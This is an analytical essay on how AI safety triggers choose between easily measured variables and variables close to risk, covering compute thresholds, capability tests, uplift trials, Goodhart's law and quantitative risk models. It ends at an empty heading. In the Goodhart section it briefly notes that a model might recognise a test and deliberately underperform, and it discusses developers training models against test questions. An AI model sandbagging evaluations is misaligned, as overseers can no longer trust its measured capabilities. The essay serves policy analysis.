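# What an AI safety trigger should track: ease of measurement against closeness to risk

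## What a safety trigger is and what its variable must do

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety trigger is a rule that requires a developer or a government to act when a stated condition is met. The condition is based on a quantity or finding called the trigger variable, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the model's score on a test. The threshold is the level of the variable at which the duty to act begins. The duty may be light, such as notifying a regulator, or heavy, such as halting development. Companies and governments began adopting such rules in 2023 to prepare for dangers that existing models did not yet pose, without slowing down the many models that never would pose them.

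The variables a trigger could track differ in how easy they are to measure and how closely they relate to the risk. A developer can calculate the computing power used to train a model before anyone has used it, but that figure is a poor guide to whether the model could help a terrorist. A trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work with the model's help tests for that danger much more directly, but it is slow and expensive.

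### One trigger in full

Karnofsky (2024) worked through one trigger in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He calls the general form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious amateur well enough that the amateur has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, the amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" means, for instance, more than 10 percent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

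Nobody can test that condition directly, because the experiment would require people to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each easier to run and further from the real question than the one before. Researchers could set novices laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps of weapons production but use a harmless stand-in, and compare those who have the model with those who do not. They could have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or they could quiz the model on chemistry and biology. Most tests in 2024 were quizzes like this. They still had some value, because a model that did badly on a quiz was unlikely to replace an expert adviser.

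The duty in the example is to deploy the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to extract such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that the duty can begin when the capability looks near, because the tests are easier than the real task and better prompts or tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

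The idea is attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little beyond the testing. Karnofsky is not neutral. He helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

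A few months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out five criteria for a good condition. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The safeguards should be hard enough to build that they need advance commitment. The potential damage should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The last criterion, and the only one about measurement, is that the description should be specific enough to guide the design of what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run.

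### Who writes triggers and what they set off

Developers write many triggers themselves, in voluntary documents known as safety frameworks. By early 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish one, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic describes the principle of its own framework as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a condition similar to Karnofsky's, that a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy such weapons. It gives no percentage for "significantly", and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The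 policy also imposes a looser duty than Karnofsky's example does. It lists what Anthropic plans to do itself, alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic declines to commit to unilaterally.

One of the triggers in OpenAI's framework has already fired. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. A company that sets its own trigger can change it even as a model approaches the threshold.

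Governments put triggers into law. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which uses a training-compute figure to single out models with "systemic risks". It also cites a US executive order, since rescinded, that placed requirements on developers whose training compute exceeded a higher figure.

Across these documents the duties fall roughly into four grades: notify someone, test the model further, add safeguards, or stop. A company can also stop without a trigger. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the training delay, according to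 The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Management chose to delay training without any stated condition requiring it.

### Types of threshold and candidate variables

Schuett and colleagues define four terms that recur in the literature. A training compute threshold is a level of computational resources used in training. A capability threshold is something a model can do. A risk threshold is a probability and a severity of harm, for example a given chance per year of a given number of deaths. A red line is a capability so dangerous that no safeguard makes it acceptable. The survey's definition of a capability threshold also includes the safeguards adequate to that capability, whereas other writers treat safeguards as the response to a crossed threshold, which separates the condition from the duty it triggers.

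The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, ranks these types by ease of measurement and closeness to risk. Compute is simple to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, because there is too little historical data and the ways of failing are not well understood. Capability thresholds lie in between, and the Forum calls them an effective compromise. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, under which a developer names an intolerable outcome and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

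A threshold in words still needs a variable. "Able to advise an amateur" is a capability, but someone has to decide from evidence whether a given model has it, and the candidates for that evidence differ greatly:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model.
- A benchmark score records how well a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks.
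- The pace of AI progress is the speed at which capabilities improve, and it bears mainly on the danger that AI systems will automate AI research.
- An uplift trial compares people who attempt a task with a model's help against people who have only the tools they would otherwise use.
- Expert judgment ranges from the verdict of a company's own staff to structured procedures for combining specialists' probability estimates.
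- Incident data record harms and losses of control that have already happened.

The choice of variable has become more pressing as models improve. Painter observed in early 2025 that researchers were finding it harder to devise tasks that models fail, and therefore harder to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. He suggested that some conditions might have to be based on measures of use or incident reports.

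### Measurability and relevance

Measurability is how cheaply, early, repeatably and objectively someone can determine a variable. A variable can do well on one of these and poorly on another. A chemistry quiz costs less than a laboratory study with recruited participants. Training compute is especially strong on earliness because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a test score requires a model to test and an incident count requires incidents. A variable is repeatable if a second team would get the same value. Capability tests often fall short here because the result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing to bring out a model's best performance. A variable is objective if its value does not depend on who is judging. Two teams may each apply a standard like "significantly help" consistently, yet differently from each other.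 An outsider's ability to confirm the value also depends on what access the developer grants.

Relevance is how closely a variable tracks the expected harm it stands for. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose a model's quiz score rises from 60 to 80 percent while amateurs keep failing at the same laboratory step. The chance of success has barely changed, so the score has little relevance over that range, even if it is measured precisely.

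A test can also be informative mainly when a model fails it. Karnofsky recommends building tests that are easier to run as prerequisites for the limit eval, because a model that fails one would presumably fail the limit eval too. Passing is much less informative, so once models pass the easier tests, developers have to run harder ones or act without knowing whether the models have the dangerous capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack that capability in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show it. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger.

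### How much relevance a duty needs

A more burdensome duty must have a variable that follows the harm more closely. This follows from Karnofsky's principle that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits lost through delay. Let *p* be the probability that a model above the threshold is dangerous, *L* the damage the duty would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the duty. The duty is worth imposing when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

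As an invented example, assume a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage. A halt that costs $1 billion and averts all of the damage is worthwhile only if more than one in ten of the models it stops are dangerous. A notice that costs $100,000 and averts 1 percent of the damage by putting officials on alert is worthwhile if more than one in a thousand are. A compute threshold above which one model in 500 is dangerous would therefore justify the notice but not the halt. If the damage were $1 trillion, the break-even rate for the halt would also fall to one in a thousand. People who fear much larger harms can therefore reasonably accept a cruder variable for a halt, and better measurement of models will not by itself settle their dispute with people who fear smaller harms.

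Like a false alarm, a miss, in which a dangerous model stays below the threshold, does more harm under some rules than others. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold may exclude small models with harmful capabilities, and concludes that compute is at best an initial filter. Other checks may still catch such a model if the rule only decides which models get extra tests, but not if the rule is the only barrier to release.

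Heavy duties also make it harder to apply a trigger objectively. A variable that leaves room for judgment is most vulnerable to bias when whoever makes the judgment would also bear the consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds, which would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

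Some recent rules match light duties to simple conditions. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve future models. That condition requires almost no measurement. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. In its policy, Anthropic also raises the possibility of earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding versions of the safeguards.

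### What experts thought in 2024

The fullest evidence on how specialists would match variables to duties comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues, carried out with OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They invited 379 people, 268 from OECD.AI's expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part and rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and only 116 people finished. The researchers never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which may have led respondents to assume that they are, and some respondents may have interpreted key terms differently. The responses were collected about two years before OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level.

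Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They agreed much less that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes (1.13) and firmly rejected leaving the choice to AI companies alone (−1.43).

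Their views on duties were as follows.

| Type of threshold crossed | Test or scrutinise further | Notify the government | Add safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.97 | 0.65 | not asked | not asked |
| Capability | not asked | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.83, if adequate safeguards are not possible |
| Red line | not asked | 1.26 | not asked | 1.27 |
| Risk | 1.49 | not asked | not asked | not asked |

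Support for capability thresholds is lower when crossing one requires a pause than when it requires safeguards, which is consistent with the cost argument. Pausing at a red line scored high, but this is less informative because the survey defined a red line as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For risk thresholds, respondents strongly favoured further scrutiny but averaged exactly zero on whether crossing one should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The authors attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Although risk is highly relevant in principle, it did not win support as the basis for a binding rule while nobody could measure it well.

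Survey respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute, although they agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In a parallel public consultation, 26 of 45 participants wanted compute thresholds to complement other types. Survey respondents were divided partly by sector. Those in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute even to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

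## Why easily measured variables often track risk poorly

Developers can record training compute early and exactly, but it is only indirectly related to harm. Economists, lawyers and measurement theorists have found the same problem in pay, regulation and testing. Some of their explanations apply to any early measurement, while others apply only when someone can gain by changing the result.

### Causal distance

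Several steps lie between a training run and a disaster. The run has to produce a dangerous capability, someone has to get access to the model and try to misuse it, and the attempt has to succeed and cause damage. Factors other than compute affect every step. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability because their data and methods differ, and a model becomes more dangerous if more people want to misuse it.

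These outside influences accumulate. If each stage depends only on the one before it plus unrelated factors, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the first and last stages is the product of the correlations between neighbouring stages. Four links of 0.8 each give 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the first variable accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in the last. A variable one step closer has a correlation of about 0.51 and accounts for about 26 percent. Even a variable close to harm can be a poor guide to it if the links are weak, since two links of 0.5 give a correlation of only 0.25.

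Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, so the figure contains no information about what happens later, such as which tools they connect to the model or how well its safeguards work. Counting operations more accurately would not add that information.

### Noise and distortion

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates two faults in the performance measures used to set pay, distortion and risk. "Risk" here means noise, the random variation that a worker cannot control. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that improve the measure and the actions that serve the real objective. An uplift trial with 20 participants is noisy because a few unusually able recruits can change the result. A count of how often a model refuses chemistry questions may contain almost no noise and still be distorted, because a developer can raise it without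 making the model less capable.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, the contract will generally not produce the best incentives. This distortion is a problem even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, for whom noise in the measure would not matter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

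Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and has no preference between spending an hour on one task or the other. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no reward for punctuality, because any such reward would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe cases where an employer should not reward a useful task even though the measure of it is perfectly reliable. Prendergast (1999), a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, reported that empirical studies had found workers on incentive contracts shifting their effort toward the rewarded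 tasks.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger. Suppose a developer has ten weeks of staff time before it releases a model whose expected harm is $100 million. The model scores 70 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer must add expensive safeguards if the final score is above 55. A week spent removing dangerous knowledge lowers the expected harm by $4 million and the score by 1 point. A week spent training the model to fail the kinds of question on the test lowers the score by 3 points and leaves the harm unchanged. The developer would like to reduce harm, but its first priority is to avoid the safeguards.

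The developer has to lower the score by 15 points to reach 55, but ten weeks of real risk reduction would lower it by only 10. If the developer spends *m* weeks lowering the score directly and 10 − *m* weeks reducing risk, it needs (10 − *m*) + 3*m* = 15, so *m* is 2.5.

| | Weeks on risk | Weeks on the score | Final score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 10 | 0 | 60 | $60 million |
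| Safeguards required above 55 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 55 | $70 million |

The trigger makes the outcome $10 million worse than having no trigger, even though the test has no random error. This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when one task instead makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. They add that an employer can restrict the competing activity instead of changing the reward. In the example, an enforceable ban on training against the test's questions would leave the score at 60, and the developer would have to add the safeguards.

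### Goodhart's law

The developer's response is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail to track a goal. Its basic model works much like a trigger. A regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and so permits whatever falls on the acceptable side of a threshold value of *M*.

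| Variant | What goes wrong | A trigger that fails in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. | A developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score, which is partly luck. |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks down at extreme values. | Legislators base a compute threshold on past models, and the link to ability fails for much larger ones. |
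| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link. | A regulator makes every developer install a filter for the test's questions, so scores fall and abilities do not. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure. | A developer alters a training run to stay just under a compute limit. |

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error, but its size is predictable. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the variance of the scores, and both are normally distributed, a version that scores 10 points below the average has a true score only 5 points below it, on average. A regulator who knows the proportions can correct for this, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat.

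Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A quiz has a similar limit, since a model that already answers every question correctly cannot score higher when it improves. In the adversarial case, the other party is usually the developer, but it could be the model if it recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

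How much harm the pressure does depends partly on how large the measure's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur, which is described by the tail of their distribution. If huge errors are not especially rare, many of the models with the most reassuring scores will have scores that are badly wrong. A regulator therefore needs to know how far off a test is at its worst as well as its average accuracy, and testing a handful of models cannot show the worst case.

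A measure also tracks risk less well when people put more effort into moving it, and that effort depends on the duty attached to the measure. A developer that only has to send a notice when its score passes 55 has little reason to spend 2.5 weeks avoiding it, but a developer facing a halt has a very strong reason to. A test that is a fair guide to risk under a light duty can therefore become a poor one under a heavy duty. Regulators who check how well a variable tracks risk before they attach a duty to it will tend to overestimate how well it will track risk afterwards.

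### Rules and standards

Developers can prepare for a test only if they know in advance what it will contain. Legal scholars have studied a related choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while an official or court settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. Among triggers, the European Union's compute threshold is a rule, and Anthropic's condition that a model can "significantly help" people make weapons is closer to a standard. The content of a standard used as a trigger must be settled after training but before release, because a verdict after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

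The choice between a rule and a standard depends on whether it is cheaper to gather the information when the law is written or when it is applied. Lawmakers pay for a rule mainly once, when they investigate the subject and write it. A standard costs money each time it is applied, because someone has to work out what it requires in that case. If a detailed rule costs $10 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply, the rule is cheaper overall once it covers more than ten models. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and a rule about them may need rewriting before it has covered that many. This favours standards for the rarest and most serious dangers, and rules for sorting large numbers of models.

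Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is fixed in advance, and does so again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). People often say that rules fit individual cases badly because they are fixed in advance, but a compute threshold catches harmless models and misses dangerous ones largely because it is a single number. A regulator could write a much more detailed rule in advance, naming the tests, the amount of elicitation and the passing score. Such a rule would fit better but cost more to write and apply. A standard can also be crude if the official who applies it looks at only one thing. Advance rules do have a particular weakness in AI, because nobody can write a good test for a capability that nobody has yet seen or understood.

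Standards can reduce distortion by bringing judgment into the decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, note that employers often add subjective assessments to offset the bad incentives created by imperfect objective measures. They also find that better objective measures sometimes justify relying more on judgment. Better measures raise the value of the continuing relationship between employer and worker, so the employer has less reason to break an unwritten promise. But if the objective measures are close to perfect, unwritten promises become impossible to sustain, because the employer loses too little by breaking them. The argument applies to triggers only where a regulator and a developer expect to keep dealing with each other.

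### Construct validity

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. In measurement theory, a construct is the abstract quality that a test is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or, in this case, the ability to help an amateur make a weapon. Construct validity is the extent to which the test measures that quality. A test can leave out part of the construct, as when a biology quiz covers facts but not the practical skill of getting an experiment to work. It can also measure something other than the construct. If a model refuses to answer, its low score may reflect the refusals rather than a lack of ability. In that case, someone who can remove the refusals will have a more dangerous model than the score suggests.

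Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found weak links between scores and harm. In 79 percent of them, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for how they did so. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Many of the benchmarks cover toxicity, bias or attempts to get round a model's refusals, so the percentages are weaker evidence about the dangerous capability tests that companies use in their frameworks.

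One of the paper's examples shows how much a pass rate can leave out. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 80.6 percent of those about violence and extremism, so it failed to refuse about nine times as often on violence and extremism. Users also raise that subject more often, in about 79 of every 10,000 queries compared with 5 for self-harm. Multiplying the failure rate by the frequency gives roughly 1 unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 650 for violence and extremism, a ratio of about 140. (The paper prints a higher figure for violence than its own formula gives.) Even this corrected number measures only how often the model complies, not whether the answers helped anyone or how much damage followed.

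### Testing the trade-off

Making a variable easier to measure does not always make it less relevant to risk. Measuring it earlier often does, because a variable read before training cannot reflect later events. Making the measurement cheaper, more repeatable or more objective does not necessarily reduce its relevance. If testers keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, developers find it harder to train against them, and the scores can become more relevant while remaining just as exact. If testers agree on a fixed amount of elicitation, their results become more repeatable, and if that amount is close to what a determined attacker would use, the results also better reflect the danger.

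A regulator can also use a quantity that is hard to measure, such as risk, to set a better threshold for one that is easier, such as capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which capabilities would exceed it, and use that estimate to set their capability thresholds. The company makes the difficult estimate in advance, so it does not have to produce a new one under pressure before each model release. If the original estimate is wrong, though, the threshold will be in the wrong place however carefully the company measures capability.

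Some variables are hard to measure and only loosely connected to harm. Risk estimates are already unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold could also give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. An estimate has both problems if it varies from one assessor to the next and shifts with the company's interests. An old benchmark can have both problems too, if its questions have leaked and its scores depend heavily on how the testers word their prompts.

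A noisy but relevant variable can be a much better choice than an exact but distorted one. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator replaces the test with an uplift trial that gives the wrong verdict one time in four, and that training against the test's questions has no effect on the trial. The developer then spends all ten weeks reducing risk, which lowers expected harm to $60 million. The trial leads to safeguards three times in four, and if these avert 80 percent of the remaining harm, they leave $12 million. The average harm is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 60, or $24 million, compared with $70 million under the exact test.

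False alarms reduce this advantage because the trial would also impose safeguards on a quarter of harmless models. If safeguards cost $20 million each time and the exact test would clear the harmless models, the noisy trial beats the exact test only when more than about one in seven of the models is dangerous. It beats having no trigger when more than about one in five is dangerous.

Regulators can also reduce noise by repeating the measurement. A majority verdict from three independent trials would be wrong about 16 percent of the time instead of 25. Repetition reduces only independent errors, so the distorted test would still give a score of 55 each time. Likewise, if all three trials use the same unrepresentative laboratory task, they share its distortion, and their agreement is no evidence that the verdict is right.

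## Capability as a necessary condition for harm

Most company safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the twelve published policies it compared, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that a company can test a model before releasing it, but can only guess how many criminals will later try to misuse it. Another is that if a model cannot help with any part of an attack, releasing it should not make the attack more common or more successful. A reliable finding that the model lacks the capability therefore rules out that route to harm.

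Finding that a model has a dangerous capability proves much less than finding that it lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that are usually applied in sequence. Crossing the first, an "enabling capability threshold", does not guarantee harm, but it means the developer should assess the danger more closely and perhaps add protection. The second applies to the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and determines whether the developer may deploy the model or train it further.

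Before a capability leads to harm, an attacker still has to gain access to the model and get past both the developer's safeguards and the victim's defences. In Karnofsky's example of a model that is very good at fraud, early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, before the losses grew very large. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, no human attacker is needed, and the outcome depends on the model's tendencies. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that researchers lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring these tendencies.

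Capability is thus necessary but not sufficient for a model to add harm. Harm in general doesn't require it, since criminals broke into networks long before they had AI. If developers could test perfectly for every relevant capability, a capability trigger would produce false alarms but no misses, which is attractive when a miss could be catastrophic.

### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues give the expected harm from one type of attack as

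E[H] = N × P × h

where N stands for attempts per year, P for the chance of success and h for the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it:

ΔE[H] = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

A model can raise any of the three terms. It might raise N by drawing in new attackers or letting existing ones work faster, P by helping attackers get past an obstacle, or h by helping them find more valuable targets. Restricting access mainly lowers N, better defences lower P, and faster recovery lowers h.

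*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a simple calculation of losses from ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. The paper checks these inputs against the gangs' likely income. At an average ransom of $165,000, each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs. That is a believable income for a criminal, whereas $20 million or $2,000 would have suggested an error in the inputs.

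### Stages that multiply

An attack usually has several stages, and all of them have to succeed. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has four stages with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Attackers make 200 attempts a year, and each successful attack causes $10 million of harm.

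| Change | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | $5 million |
| First stage rises from 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.005 | $10 million |
| Third stage rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.0125 | $25 million |
| Attempts rise from 200 to 600 | 0.0025 | $15 million |

The first stage already succeeds half the time, so a model that makes it certain only doubles the harm. A model that raises the third stage's success rate to 0.5 multiplies the harm by five. Developers who test only the first stage would see a perfect score but learn little about the danger. Tripling the number of attempts also increases the harm more than perfecting the first stage does, and no test of skill would detect that increase.

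The importance of a capability also changes as other tools improve. Making the first stage certain adds $5 million in the original case. Once something else has raised the probability of the third stage to 0.5, the same improvement adds $25 million. A threshold that was right when a company set it can therefore become too lenient even if the capability it describes hasn't changed.

The formula is exact only if the chance used for each stage is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and pass each of two stages 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each stage 10 percent of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. But 41 percent of groups actually pass both, because nine in ten of the groups that reach the second stage are skilled.

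Some stages have substitutes. An intruder can get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance of passing the stage is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.19. If the third stage in the example has two such routes, the overall chance of success rises from 0.0025 to 0.00475 without any help from AI. A model that raises either route's chance to 0.5 increases the overall chance to 0.01375, but a test that covers only the other route would show no change. If the attacker can try only one route, for instance because the first attempt would alert the victim, the chance for the stage is that of the chosen route.

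### Working back from acceptable risk

This arithmetic also works in reverse. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a level of acceptable risk, which requires a risk model, meaning a map of the routes from a capability to a harm. Suppose a regulator accepts up to $20 million a year of expected harm in the four-stage example. With 200 attempts a year and $10 million of harm from each success, the chance that an attempt succeeds can be at most 0.01. If the model helps only with the third stage, the chance of success at that stage can rise to 0.4 before expected harm exceeds the limit, so the capability threshold belongs there. If the model would also attract enough new attackers to double the number of attempts, the threshold falls to 0.2.

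Other industries already state acceptable risk in numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one failure per billion flight-hours, counting failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. A common unit such as deaths or dollars would let a company hold cyber and biological dangers to the same standard. Capability thresholds written separately for each field may allow much more risk in one than in another. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may not get access or defences may improve.

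Somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make these choices. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds to inform, but not determine, where capability thresholds are set.

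Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to build the risk model. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage, and the harm per success.
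3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical rates and case studies.
4. Choose key risk indicators, usually benchmarks. A suitable benchmark still distinguishes between the best models, has the confidence of researchers, and resembles the stage in question.
5. Ask specialists how each value would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
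6. Combine the answers by simulation. Each run draws one value from the range for every quantity, and many runs together give a distribution of annual harm.

The result is a claim such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90 percent confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Later evidence can contradict such a claim, for example if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues also ran a small check on their baseline estimates. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false ones, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

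The method is known to understate some harms. Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more people would presumably attack if success became easier. The ranges they collect describe uncertainty about averages, so they miss much of the risk from rare, enormous events, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. The method is also slow, since one risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

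Outside cybersecurity, data are much scarcer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on risk estimates for advanced AI and no relevant historical data on loss of control. Anterola and colleagues applied the six steps to biological weapons but gave no numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed a usable value for N, P or h. The closest thing to a test of the whole chain is a set of laboratory trials by Anthropic, but they follow no common standard and outsiders cannot replicate them. Researchers can still use the formula to decide which stage to study next.

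### A cyber threshold in dollars

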